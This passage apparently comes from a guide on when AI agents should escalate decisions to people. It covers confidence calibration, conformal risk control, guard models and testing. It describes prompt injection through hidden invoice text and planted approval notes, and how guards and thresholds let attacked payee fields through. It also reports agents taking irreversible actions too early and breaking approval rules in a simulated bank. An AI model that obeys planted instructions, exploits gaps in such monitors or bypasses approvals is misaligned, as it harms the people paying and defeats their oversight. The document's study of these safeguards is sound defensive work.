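| Model | Neither | Costs stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
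| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 64% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-5-mini | 65% | 76% | 73% | 87% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, neither change helped much on its own. Reasoning improved its predictions but made it escalate less, so it acted too often. Combining the two changes helped both models, though the reasoning runs used only 50 cases per condition instead of 250.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy off the signal, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of asking. The model then chose correctly in nearly 100% of cases, including on the film task, which was not in its training.

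Without the signal, the score fell to about 84% on the hotel and loan tasks. The model made up an accuracy figure, typically 75–85%, and did the rest of the calculation correctly. At the 4-to-1 cost ratio, where the exact accuracy matters most, it was right only 48–68% of the time. Training had taught the model to apply the cost rule, which a few lines of code can do, but not to judge its own accuracy. Most deployers will find it simpler to do the calculation outside the model, using accuracy measured on their own past cases.

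### Calibration in newer models

The models in that study are smaller or older than those many deployers use in late 2026. Results for newer models vary widely. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on 41 finance questions, three times each, using a folder of documents as the source for answers. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence was typically about 98%, but only about 82% of its answers were right. When the stated confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was 90% or more, it matched the model's accuracy if the folder held only relevant documents, and was about 5 points too high if those documents were buried among others.

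The difference affects how well a confidence threshold works. Suppose a deployer had sent a person every answer with a confidence score below 90% in the harder version, with buried documents. The person would have received 37 of Fable 5's 118 scored answers, including 14 of its 23 errors, but only 5 of GPT-5.6-sol's 123, including 4 of its 26 errors. With the easier folders, GPT-5.6-sol scored all 123 answers at 90% or above, so the person would have received none of them. The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gaps may be narrower.

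GPT-6 models are also overconfident. When Liu and colleagues asked gpt-6-sol to judge texts, its stated confidence was 16 percentage points above its accuracy. It stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. Four of the five decision models were only 4 to 12 points overconfident. The dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence among the decision models, while the choice of model explained only 15%. A published calibration figure is therefore a poor substitute for a test on the deployer's own invoices or contracts.

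Some models do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25%. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did not find this pattern in the model families they tested.

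More thinking or training doesn't reliably fix a model's confidence scores. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after solving a problem. Confidence was generally better calibrated afterwards, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's calibration became substantially worse on logic problems. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies an obstacle to reward-based training. A model that almost always states 95% rarely states 60%, so the training has few chances to reward the lower figure. The paper proposes first training the model on examples that broaden the range of confidence levels it states.

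Other tests measure whether models hold back when they should. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions a model fails to get right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. A version of Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, at 79%, but its net score of 67 (correct minus wrong) implies wrong answers on about 12% of questions, or 57% of those it doesn't get right. The model with the most correct answers is therefore not the one that holds back most reliably. On HiL-Bench, which tests whether agents notice missing information and ask for it, Scale Labs lists Meta's Muse Wonder first with 79.7, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 65.3.

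### When one action depends on several judgements

To pay an invoice correctly, an agent may have to judge whether the invoice is genuine, whether the goods arrived and whether the price matches the order. If the agent is 95% sure of each judgement and the judgements are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. With ten such judgements, it is about 60%.

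Latif and colleagues make this argument for voice agents, which must judge whether someone is speaking to them, whether that person may give the order, and what the person said. In their cost example, an agent needs 85% confidence for a reversible action and 97% for an irreversible one. An overall confidence of 86% is just enough for the first and far too low for the second, but an agent that reports only its confidence in the words it heard would report 95%.

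Multiplying the confidence figures assumes that errors are independent. Even if they aren't, the chance that every judgement is right can't exceed the confidence in the weakest one. With three judgements at 95%, that chance lies between 85%, if the errors never coincide, and 95%, if they always do. The range can be much wider. Lin and colleagues describe two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives 25%, but the true figure is 50% if both steps depend on the same coin flip and need the same result, and zero if they need opposite results. The confidence for each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases.

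The deployer therefore has to test the agent's confidence against the result of the whole task. Lin and colleagues tested four models this way at several points during tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the result better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all points also hid overconfidence late in the task, when an agent may be about to pay or sign.

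### Confidence or consequences?

Deployers can trigger a review when the agent is unsure, when the action could do serious harm, or in either case. The argument for using confidence is that consequences alone can't distinguish a routine $1,500 invoice from a strange one. A rule based only on the amount approves both and needlessly sends every routine $3,000 invoice to a manager.

Even imperfect confidence scores can help choose which cases to escalate. When Liu and colleagues passed their best decision model's least confident verdicts to a second model, accuracy rose by 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five kinds of error but barely improved on the other two. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), a model kept its first method if its confidence was at least 70 and otherwise switched to one that used more computation. This rule solved as many problems as a more elaborate policy, with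 less computation. Both experiments escalated to more AI, so they support ranking cases by confidence but not any particular human review process.

One reason to rely on consequences alone is that an agent can be confident and wrong. An agent that misreads an invoice may be sure of its reading, and one that accepts a planted approval note may give the payment a high confidence score. Latif and colleagues cite a test called AgentAbstain, which pairs each task with a slightly altered version that the agent should not carry out. The best of 17 frontier models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and some agents took irreversible actions before recognising that they should have stopped. A $2,000 hard limit applies however sure the agent is, and it stays the same when the developer updates the model.

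Sánchez instead proposes replacing confidence with evidence that a person can check. An invoice agent could attach the delivery record to each proposed payment, and the payment system could reject any proposal without one. This would help when the agent is confident but wrong about a delivery, though it would not reveal a forged record.

The choice between a rule based on the agent's confidence and one based on consequences depends partly on whether software can determine the consequences, as it can for payments and most prescriptions. For contract clauses, the model often has to estimate the harm itself, so a rule based on consequences may still depend on the model's uncertain judgment.

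Most practical schemes combine the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that escalates if confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Latif and colleagues instead raise the required confidence as the possible damage grows. For an irreversible action scored at 98%, the first scheme makes the agent ask a person, while the second lets it act because 98% exceeds the required 97%. If actions scored at 98% are right only 82% of the time, as they were for GPT-5.6-sol, the second scheme fails where errors do the most damage. The first is safer for serious harms because high confidence can never remove a review that another condition requires.

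*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) uses a separate small model to decide whether to execute, ask about or refuse each proposed action. According to the paper, guards with only two labels, safe and unsafe, send every uncertain case to the user, who learns to approve them without checking. The operator can make the model more or less cautious by changing one threshold, but has to set it by hand, and finding a good value for a new workplace may take some trial and error.

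## Can a threshold keep the rate of wrong actions below a stated limit?

A threshold can keep the average rate of wrong actions below a stated limit, as long as new cases resemble the past cases the deployer used to set it. The deployer needs past cases with known outcomes and a score that ranks them, such as the agent's confidence. The score doesn't have to be calibrated. If it ranks cases badly, the limit still holds, but the agent has to escalate more cases.

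The limit applies only to the average error rate, so an agent can stay within a 1% limit and still be wrong far more often on the cases it handles itself, on a small group of patients, or on the most important field of a payment.

### How conformal risk control works

The standard method is conformal risk control. Take a company with 999 past invoices. For each one, it knows what the agent proposed, how confident the agent was and whether the proposal was right. It can then replay any cut-off, since the agent would have paid every invoice scored at or above the cut-off and escalated the rest. An invoice gets a loss of 1 if the agent would have paid it wrongly, and 0 if the agent would have paid it correctly or escalated it. The company starts with a strict cut-off and loosens it for as long as the losses satisfy a rule that Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic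 Losses*, restates:

(total loss + 1) / (number of cases + 1) ≤ risk limit

With 999 invoices and a risk limit of 1%, the total loss plus 1 can be at most 10, so the cut-off may allow at most 9 wrong payments. Here are some invented results:

| Cut-off | Invoices the agent pays | Wrong payments | Corrected average loss | Within the 1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 520 | 3 | 0.4% | Yes |
| 97% | 750 | 9 | 1.0% | Yes |
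| 95% | 840 | 16 | 1.7% | No |

Of these three, the company would choose 97%.

The extra 1 in the rule stands for the next invoice, which brings the total to 1,000 when added to the 999 old ones. If it is the same kind of invoice as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. A cut-off that allows at most 10 wrong payments among all 1,000 therefore gives the next invoice at most a 1% chance of being paid wrongly. Because the company doesn't know the next invoice's outcome yet, it assumes that payment will be wrong and allows only 9 wrong payments among the old invoices. This assumption can make the cut-off stricter than necessary, but not too loose.

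The argument depends on the old and new cases being exchangeable, which means that the order in which they arrived carries no information. This condition fails if suppliers change their invoice templates, the developer updates the model, or the company calibrates on easy invoices and then gives the agent hard ones.

Even when the assumption holds, one company's rate can be above the limit. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data as well as the new case. If many companies each used 999 cases to set the loosest cut-off the rule allows, their true rates of wrong payments would average 1%, but about 46% of the companies would be above 1%, and one in forty would be above 1.7%. A company that wants to be 95% sure that its own rate is below 1% can allow at most 4 wrong payments in calibration, instead of 9.

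### All cases, or only those the agent handles

An escalated invoice has a loss of 0, so the 1% limit applies to all invoices, not just the ones the agent pays. At the 97% cut-off in the table, the agent wrongly pays 9 of 999 invoices, or 0.9%. But it pays only 750 of them, so 1.2% of its payments are wrong.

When an agent acts on few cases, the error rate among its actions can be much higher than the error rate across all cases. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, used conformal risk control to decide when a small open model, Qwen3-8B, should submit its answers to maths problems. On one hard benchmark, with wrong submissions limited to 6.5% of all problems, calibration cut them from 30.3% to 5.8%. However, the model then submitted answers to only about 22% of the problems, so roughly a quarter of its submitted answers were wrong. Chen and Li state clearly that their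 limit does not apply to the error rate among submitted answers, but a deployer who saw only "5.8% wrong" could easily miss this.

A company adding up its losses can use the rate of wrong actions across all cases, but a patient whose prescription the agent has just renewed has more reason to care about the rate of wrong renewals among those the agent approved. A written rule should specify which rate it limits, because an auditor can't test it otherwise.

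The error rate among the cases an agent acts on is harder to guarantee. The proof of conformal risk control requires that a stricter cut-off never increases the loss. A stricter cut-off never increases the number of wrong payments, but it can increase the share of payments that are wrong. If the agent pays 40 invoices at a cut-off of 99.9% and one is wrong, its error rate is 2.5%, worse than the 1.2% at a cut-off of 97%.

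Angelopoulos proves a weaker guarantee for this rate, which allows it to exceed the limit by some slack. The slack depends on how many places the cut-off moves in the ranking when the deployer leaves out one calibration case. With 999 calibration cases, a 1% limit and a typical shift of one place, the slack is roughly 0.2 percentage points if the agent acts on most cases. Scores that rank cases well tend to give stable cut-offs and therefore little slack.

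### How many cases the agent must pass on

Some limits are out of reach unless the agent escalates a lot. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share of cases that an agent must pass on to meet a limit on the cases it keeps:

(μ − α) / (M − α)

Here μ is the average loss if the agent acts on everything, α is the risk limit, and M is the largest possible loss from a single case. If the agent is wrong 8% of the time, the limit is 1%, and each error causes a loss of 1, the minimum is 0.07/0.99, or about 7.1%.

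Suppose an agent gets 80 of 1,000 cases wrong. If the score used to choose which cases to escalate were perfect, the agent would escalate only wrong ones. After 70 escalations, 10 errors would remain among 930 cases, slightly over 1%. After 71, 9 errors would remain among 929 cases, just under 1%.

No real score is perfect, so agents have to escalate more than this. With a score that carries no information, the error rate among the cases the agent keeps stays at 8% wherever the cut-off is, so the agent has to escalate everything. A limit on the rate over all cases is far more lenient. The same agent could act on a randomly chosen eighth of its cases and stay within 1%, because 8% of 12.5% is 1%, but it would still be wrong in 8% of the cases it acts on.

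The minimum share of cases the agent must escalate rises when single errors are smaller, because each escalation then removes less loss. Suppose the agent fills in forms, the loss is the share of fields it gets wrong, and it never gets more than a third of the fields on a form wrong. With the same 8% average loss and 1% limit, it must escalate at least 22% of forms.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and limit, with limits of up to 20%. The best of three methods found an acceptable cut-off in only 80 (11%), and none of the 80 exceeded its limit on the test data. So when new cases resembled the old ones, the method usually failed safely, because it certified no cut-off. The models were fairly small open ones with high error rates, and a stronger model would yield an acceptable cut-off more often. On extracting data into a fixed format, where the average loss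 was only 3%, even these models could meet a 10% limit without escalating any cases.

Teams should measure the agent's error rate before working on the threshold. If the rate is far above the limit, a better model or a narrower class of actions will help more than a better threshold.

### When new cases differ from the old ones

Kotte also set cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another, for example setting them on one collection of factual questions and applying them to a second. Cut-offs calibrated once, in advance, exceeded the 10% limit on 14 of 16 such transfers. A method that kept adjusting the cut-off in response to errors also exceeded the limit on 14 of 16, at each of the seven adjustment speeds tried.

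These transfers were a severe test because the average loss on the new data was between 40% and 84%. Any method that met the limit would have had to abstain on at least a third of cases, and on more than four fifths in the worst dataset. With less severe changes, such as training on earlier documents and testing on later ones, the fixed cut-off exceeded its limit in 15 of 25 settings, while the adjusting cut-off did so in only 1.

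A monitor that received the outcome of every case, including those the model did not act on, stayed within the limit on all 16 transfers. Kotte proves that this full feedback is necessary if the cases can change in any way at all, because a procedure that receives outcomes only for the cases it acts on can always be made to break the limit. Many deployers instead lack outcomes for the cases the agent did act on. For example, an accounts manager sees every escalated invoice, but nobody looks at the ones the agent paid unless a supplier complains. To have full feedback, the company would need to check those payments too.

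Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* that when the cases change slightly, the average rate of wrong actions can rise by no more than the statistical distance between the old and new cases. If 3% of a company's invoices now come from a newly bought subsidiary and the rest are like the old ones, a threshold that kept the rate within 1% will keep it within 4%. This bound is useful only when the deployer knows how much the cases have changed.

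*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) covers a harder case, in which the model changes while in use. Its example is a hospital that updates its question-answering model every week and has agreed that at most 5% of released answers may fail an automatic check of doses, drug conflicts and citations. The method keeps a running tally for each of 15 possible cut-offs. A tally grows when an answer that its cut-off would have released passes the check, and shrinks sharply when such an answer fails. The system uses the loosest cut-off whose tally has reached a preset level, and releases nothing if none has.

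The resulting guarantee covers the answers released and holds at every moment, not just on average over a long period. The limit is 5% plus a margin that starts wide and shrinks as the hospital releases more answers. The guarantee also assumes that conditions don't drift too quickly. In tests on eight benchmarks and several live runs with changing models, this method was the only one of ten that always kept to its guarantee without refusing to act. It needs an automatic check of every answer, which a hospital may have for doses but a law firm is unlikely to have for whether accepting a clause is wise.

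### CORA: a harm limit for phone agents

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Before each action, a model called the Guardian scores its risk, given the current screen and the user's goal. If the score is below the cut-off, CORA executes the action. Otherwise, a second model recommends asking the user to confirm, having the agent reconsider, or stopping. To resist commands planted in on-screen text, CORA also locks the user's goal at the start and treats any text on the screen as evidence, never as an instruction.

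On 1,075 held-out steps with a 5% limit, CORA executed about 90% of steps, and 2.4% of all steps were both harmful and executed, well within the limit. Its calibrated cut-off was 0.952 on the Guardian's risk scale. A fixed cut-off of 0.9 lowered the share of harmful executed steps to 1.9%. In counts, the calibrated cut-off let through 10 more steps than the fixed one, and 6 of them were harmful. By the cost rule, a person should have reviewed all 10 unless a harmful step cost barely more than a review. The best threshold may therefore keep the rate of harmful executed steps well below the stated limit.

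The results on a separate set of 150 deliberately harmful tasks depend on which rate one uses:

| Agent | Harmful and executed, as a share of all steps | Harmful, as a share of executed steps |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGLM without a guard | 3.58% | 6.42% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 5.34% |

CORA looks worse than the unguarded agent on the first measure and better on the second because it executed about 80% of steps, while the unguarded agent executed roughly half. CORA's rate was 4.37% on the first measure, which is within the 5% limit, and 5.34% on the second, which is above it. The limit applies to the first measure, although Feng, Du and colleagues at one point describe a 1% setting as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, which is the second measure. The guarantee did not formally cover these tasks because they came from a different source than the calibration data.

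The comparison is rough because some of the paper's figures don't fit its definitions. For GPT-5, the paper reports harmful steps as 0.40% of all steps but 0.34% of executed steps, which is impossible if both percentages count the same harmful steps.

### Separate limits for payee, amount and message

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests with named fields. A payment request might contain a payee, an amount and a message. If an attacker alters the request by hiding text in an invoice, a changed message may do little harm, but a changed payee sends the money to the attacker.

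Rahman and colleagues show how one limit for all fields can hide this. In their test data, about 12% of fields named a recipient, account or other target. A 1% limit allows 10 violations in 1,000 fields, and all 10 could be among the roughly 120 target fields, a rate of about 8%. In one of their tests, violations occurred in 2.9% of fields, well below the overall limit of 10%, but the system let through every attacked target field.

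Their solution is to run conformal risk control separately for each type of field, giving each type its own limit and cut-off. The score measures how much more closely a field's value resembles the untrusted text the agent has read than it resembles the user's request. If the score exceeds the cut-off, the system replaces the value with a trusted one, blocks the call or escalates. The researchers tested this on recorded runs in which six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were under attack. They then changed the model or the type of attack in eight ways and checked whether a 2% limit on target fields still held without recalibration.

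| Defence | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Harmless fields blocked or changed | Limit held after a change of model or attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 0% | Not reported |
| Simpler threshold for each field | 27.2% | 6.6% | 61% |
| Separate calibrated limits | 9.9% | 30.6% | 100% |

Separate limits for each field type gave the best protection, but the agent finished few tasks. The gap narrowed when the system replaced suspicious values instead of rejecting calls: the agent finished 25.2% of tasks with separate limits and 32.3% with the simpler threshold. Most of the improvement in reliability came from treating field types separately. Fixed cut-offs for each type, without the conformal correction, also kept errors within the limits in all eight changed conditions, though they did worse than the calibrated cut-offs after both were reset on new data.

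Rare fields are a problem for this approach. Even with no violations in calibration, the corrected average is 1/(n + 1) for n cases, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. Each calibration set had at most 22 password-type fields. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled these with other high-risk fields, which gives a guarantee for the group but not for passwords alone.

When attacks are rare, a low overall violation rate is weak evidence that an agent resists them. If one payment in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, an agent that obeys all of them has a violation rate of 0.1%, well below a 1% limit. To measure resistance to attack, the deployer has to calibrate on attacked cases alone, an approach Rahman and colleagues also describe. Attackers can also adapt. When the system could no longer match the attacker's exact text, a simpler threshold set on the old attacks let through 4.8%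 of violations on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating reduced this to almost zero, but the system then blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

A hard limit is usually better for payees, because a payment system that accepts only verified accounts doesn't have to estimate how suspicious a new one looks. Calibrated limits are more useful for fields that have no list of verified values.

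### Acting or deferring after a debate

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability from similar past cases instead of using one cut-off on a score. Three models answer a question and debate it for up to four rounds. After each round, the system records the average probability the models give the leading answer and that answer's lead over the runner-up. It finds the past debates with the most similar figures and calculates how often their leading answers were right. It then subtracts one margin for differences between the debates and another for chance. If the result is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise the debate continues, and after the fourth round the case goes to a person.

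The deployer sets a limit on wrong actions, as a share of all cases. From this limit, the system subtracts 3 percentage points in case the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance, and 2 for the information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. A limit of 22% leaves 17%, so the system acts only when its cautious estimate of accuracy is at least 83%.

On the four datasets where the method worked well, the system acted on 28–84% of cases and was right on 89–97% of those. Its rate of wrong actions was only 9–12% of the stated limit. But the limits were 22–38%, and on each dataset the limit was higher than the error rate of the models' final answers, so a system that always waited for the final answer and acted on it would also have stayed within the limit. On the easiest dataset, the models were wrong about 5% of the time and the limit was 22%.

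The method also made no better choices than a simple confidence threshold tuned to act on the same share of cases. On three of the four datasets, a tuned learned model was slightly more accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that their method's advantage is that it turns a declared budget into a rule before deployment, without searching for a threshold for each task. This argument is less convincing because they also chose each budget from the training data, partly so that the system would use no more than a tenth of the budget. The assumptions behind the reserved margins are also hard to verify, and the paper's tests can only expose bad ones.

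### Severity, small groups and long tasks

A loss of 1 for every wrong action treats a $20 mistake like a $10,000 one. Conformal risk control can use amounts of money instead, provided there is a maximum. If no payment exceeds $10,000 and the company accepts an average loss of $20 per invoice, the rule for 999 invoices becomes

(total loss + $10,000) / 1,000 ≤ $20

Losses on the calibration invoices can then total at most $10,000, so one worst-case mistake would use up the whole allowance. With fewer than 499 invoices, no cut-off would qualify even if the agent had made no mistakes. The method therefore works poorly for rare disasters, where the maximum loss is huge and past cases include few or no examples.

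The guarantee also covers only what the deployer counts as an error. Khosravi and Huo point out that their guarantee applies only to errors as the automatic check defines them, and that other harms need other safeguards. In their hospital example, an answer with a correct dose and a valid citation passes the check even if it doesn't address the patient's real problem.

Small groups of people pose the same problem as rare fields. If 5% of a clinic's renewals are for patients with kidney disease, a 1% limit on the error rate across all renewals allows an error rate of up to 20% for those patients. If the clinic has enough past cases, it can set a separate limit for them. Otherwise, it can send their renewals to a clinician.

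A 1% error rate per step means an error in about 18% of 20-step tasks, if the errors are independent. A wrong early step can also change what the agent sees afterwards, so later steps stop resembling the calibration data. The deployer can instead treat each whole task as one case, with a loss of 1 if any step goes wrong. The limit then applies to tasks, but 999 calibration cases require 999 complete tasks, rather than about 50 tasks of 20 steps each.

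Even this approach misses some failures unless the deployer defines the loss to include them. Rahman and colleagues note that their field limits don't cover choosing the wrong tool, making calls in the wrong order or leaving out a necessary action. An agent that overlooks an invoice proposes no payment, so a payment threshold has nothing to stop.

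## How much testing should come before an agent acts alone?

How much testing an agent needs depends on how rare its serious errors must be. A deployer that tests an agent on 1,000 cases representative of its future work and finds no serious errors can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 such cases without a serious error. Someone also has to work out which of the agent's actions were right, which is often harder than collecting the cases.

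### How many clean cases support a claim

Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that the risk of a complication may be substantial even if nobody has seen one. If an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n when n is above 30.

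The 3 comes from allowing about a 5% chance that an agent passes the test by luck. An agent with a true error rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance (0.997^1,000) of getting through 1,000 cases without an error, and an agent with a higher error rate has a smaller chance. After 250 cases without an error, dividing 3 by 250 gives a limit of 1.2%. The University of York describes a stricter version that allows a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, which raises the limit after 1,000 error-free cases from 0.30% to 0.37%.

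The limit rises once errors occur:

| Serious errors found | 95% upper limit after 1,000 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30% | 299 |
| 1 | 0.47% | 473 |
| 2 | 0.63% | 628 |
| 5 | 1.05% | 1,049 |

A lower confidence level requires fewer test cases. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing learned control systems, calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 cases with no failures, 77 with one failure or 105 with two.

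Requiring zero serious errors in testing can reject a good agent. If the agent's true rate of serious errors is 0.1%, well below a limit of 0.3%, it still has a 63% chance of making at least one in 1,000 cases. A test of about 3,050 cases that allows up to four serious errors supports the same 0.3% limit and gives the agent about an 80% chance of passing.

A deployer should use the upper limit to check whether an agent meets a risk limit, and a best estimate of the error rate to calculate expected costs. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the upper limit to compare options. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 100 cases and a clerk makes 100 in 10,000. The agent's upper limit is 3% and the clerk's measured rate is 1%, but this doesn't show that the agent is worse, because it was tested on far fewer cases.

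All these figures assume the cases are independent and drawn at random from the work the agent will do. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI procedure for deciding whether an agent is ready to deploy, does not count repeated runs of one case as new cases. Running 100 invoices ten times each therefore supports a limit of about 3%, not 0.3%. The procedure also keeps cases from the same patient or customer together in the analysis, because 1,000 invoices from five suppliers may contain only five templates.

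### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest, by how closely the test resembles the agent acting alone.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks | Which models are worth testing, and how they tend to fail | The error rate on the deployer's own cases |
| The deployer's own past cases | Accuracy on familiar work, and which rule fits it | How the agent copes with new cases and live systems |
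| Running unseen beside staff | Accuracy on current cases, with the information available at the time | What happens after the agent acts |
| Live use with prior review | Whether the agent can finish real tasks with staff | How it would do without the reviewer |
| Live use with retrospective review | What happens when the agent acts alone | The rate of very rare harms |

The order doesn't account for sample size. Testing on 20,000 past invoices may reveal a rare error that testing on 500 live ones misses, so a deployer needs several kinds of evidence.

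Public benchmarks are cheap, but many have flaws. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that nearly every benchmark paper had a weakness in at least one area of validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to. The answer key can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a popular customer-service benchmark, because earlier research had found errors in them. NIST, the US standards institute, accepts in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective, but considers them useful when time, expertise or money is short. A poor result on relevant tasks is a good reason to drop a model early.

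A deployer can use past cases to test the whole rule, including which cases go to a person. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems this way on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury after a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 would have looked equal in a benchmark table, since on their own they got 72.8% and 72.5% right. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

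In one procedure, the deployer chooses a rule using one set of cases, freezes it, and tests it on a separate set. The rule qualifies only if the lower confidence limit on its success rate, not just the average, is above the target. If it fails, the deployer may not adjust it and test it again on the same cases.

Tests on past cases can still make an agent look more reliable than it is. *TRIAGE*, on diagnostic AI, warns that tests on stored data can greatly overestimate reliability in a clinic, where staff face time pressure, interruptions and incomplete information. A stored invoice file may also include a credit note that arrived a week after the decision, giving the agent information it wouldn't have had at the time.

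Hiding the agent's output from staff during testing avoids this problem. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care or operations. Staff do their usual work while the agent records what it would have done. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a team in Britain's National Health Service hid an AI system's results from radiologists and clinicians, reviewed them later, and used the findings to choose settings and prepare a safety case. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that methods for such trials vary hugely and that clear guidelines are lacking.

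Silent running works better for testing a single decision than a long task, because the agent's actions aren't carried out. If an invoice agent tries to message the warehouse, the message isn't sent, so the test can't show how the agent would have handled the reply. Live use with prior review can show this, but the share of proposals that reviewers approve doesn't measure the agent's accuracy, because they may approve its mistakes. Only live use without prior review shows what happens when nobody is there to stop an error, and any error found this way has already taken effect.

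### Agreement, correctness and harm

Testers often score an agent by its rate of agreement with an expert, but a high score can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a clinician would refuse 20 of 1,000 prescription renewals as unsafe. An agent that renews everything agrees with the clinician 98% of the time and misses every unsafe case. The deployer should therefore report both overall agreement and the share of unsafe cases the agent caught.

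Experts also disagree with each other. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists judged an AI auditor's warnings. They used the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on which urologist's judgments were used as the standard. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (2026), three physicians judged answers to questions about health records, with their majority vote as the reference. Their agreement score was 0.566, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

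A second reviewer shows where experts disagree. Both reviewers should judge each case without seeing the agent's answer or each other's, and the deployer should decide beforehand how to settle disagreements, for example with a third reviewer. If the reviewers disagree about whether a renewal exceeded the maximum dose, at least one of them made a mistake. But if they disagree about whether a contract clause is acceptable, the test may show only that the agent's answers fall within the range of expert opinion.

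The second reviewer should check the cases where the agent and the first expert disagreed, plus a random sample of those where they agreed. Checking only the disagreements saves time, but it can only raise the agent's score, because it may turn apparent errors into correct answers and never finds cases where both were wrong.

An agent can make an acceptable decision and still fail to carry it out properly. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. On the tasks given as a single assignment, the models made an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them (30%). In nine other tasks that required approval, the models broke the approval rules in 41 of the 255 attempts in which they executed the action. Grok 4.7 never broke the rules, while Gemini 4 Argon broke them in 17 of 64 attempts.

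An agent can also cause harm by doing too little. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a medical benchmark that scores harm from omissions as well as from bad advice. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), the benchmark now covers 1,100 tasks, and the tested systems' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A test that counts only wrong actions would give a perfect score to an agent that never acted, and would miss most of these errors.

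Severity-weighted scoring counts serious errors more heavily. Rabanser and colleagues give a violation 0.25, 0.5 or 1 point for low, medium or high severity, then multiply the violation rate by the average severity. These weights are too close together for many deployers. Forty late emails rated low severity would score 10 points, the same as ten dangerous prescriptions rated high. A deployer can instead weight errors by the harm they would cause in its own work. Serious errors still need a separate limit, and Rabanser and colleagues likewise leave safety out of their overall reliability score.

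### Consistency over repeated runs

An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row, if the runs are independent. Pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed, and pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Many papers report neither for k above 1, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that too many rely on a single run.

Runs of the same task are far from independent, because some tasks are much harder than others for a given model. Rupawalla ran each task eight times. The table covers the 25 single-assignment tasks, and its last column shows the results we would expect if runs were independent and every task had the same success rate.

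| Model | Runs that fully succeeded | Tasks that succeeded all eight times | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% | 0.1% |
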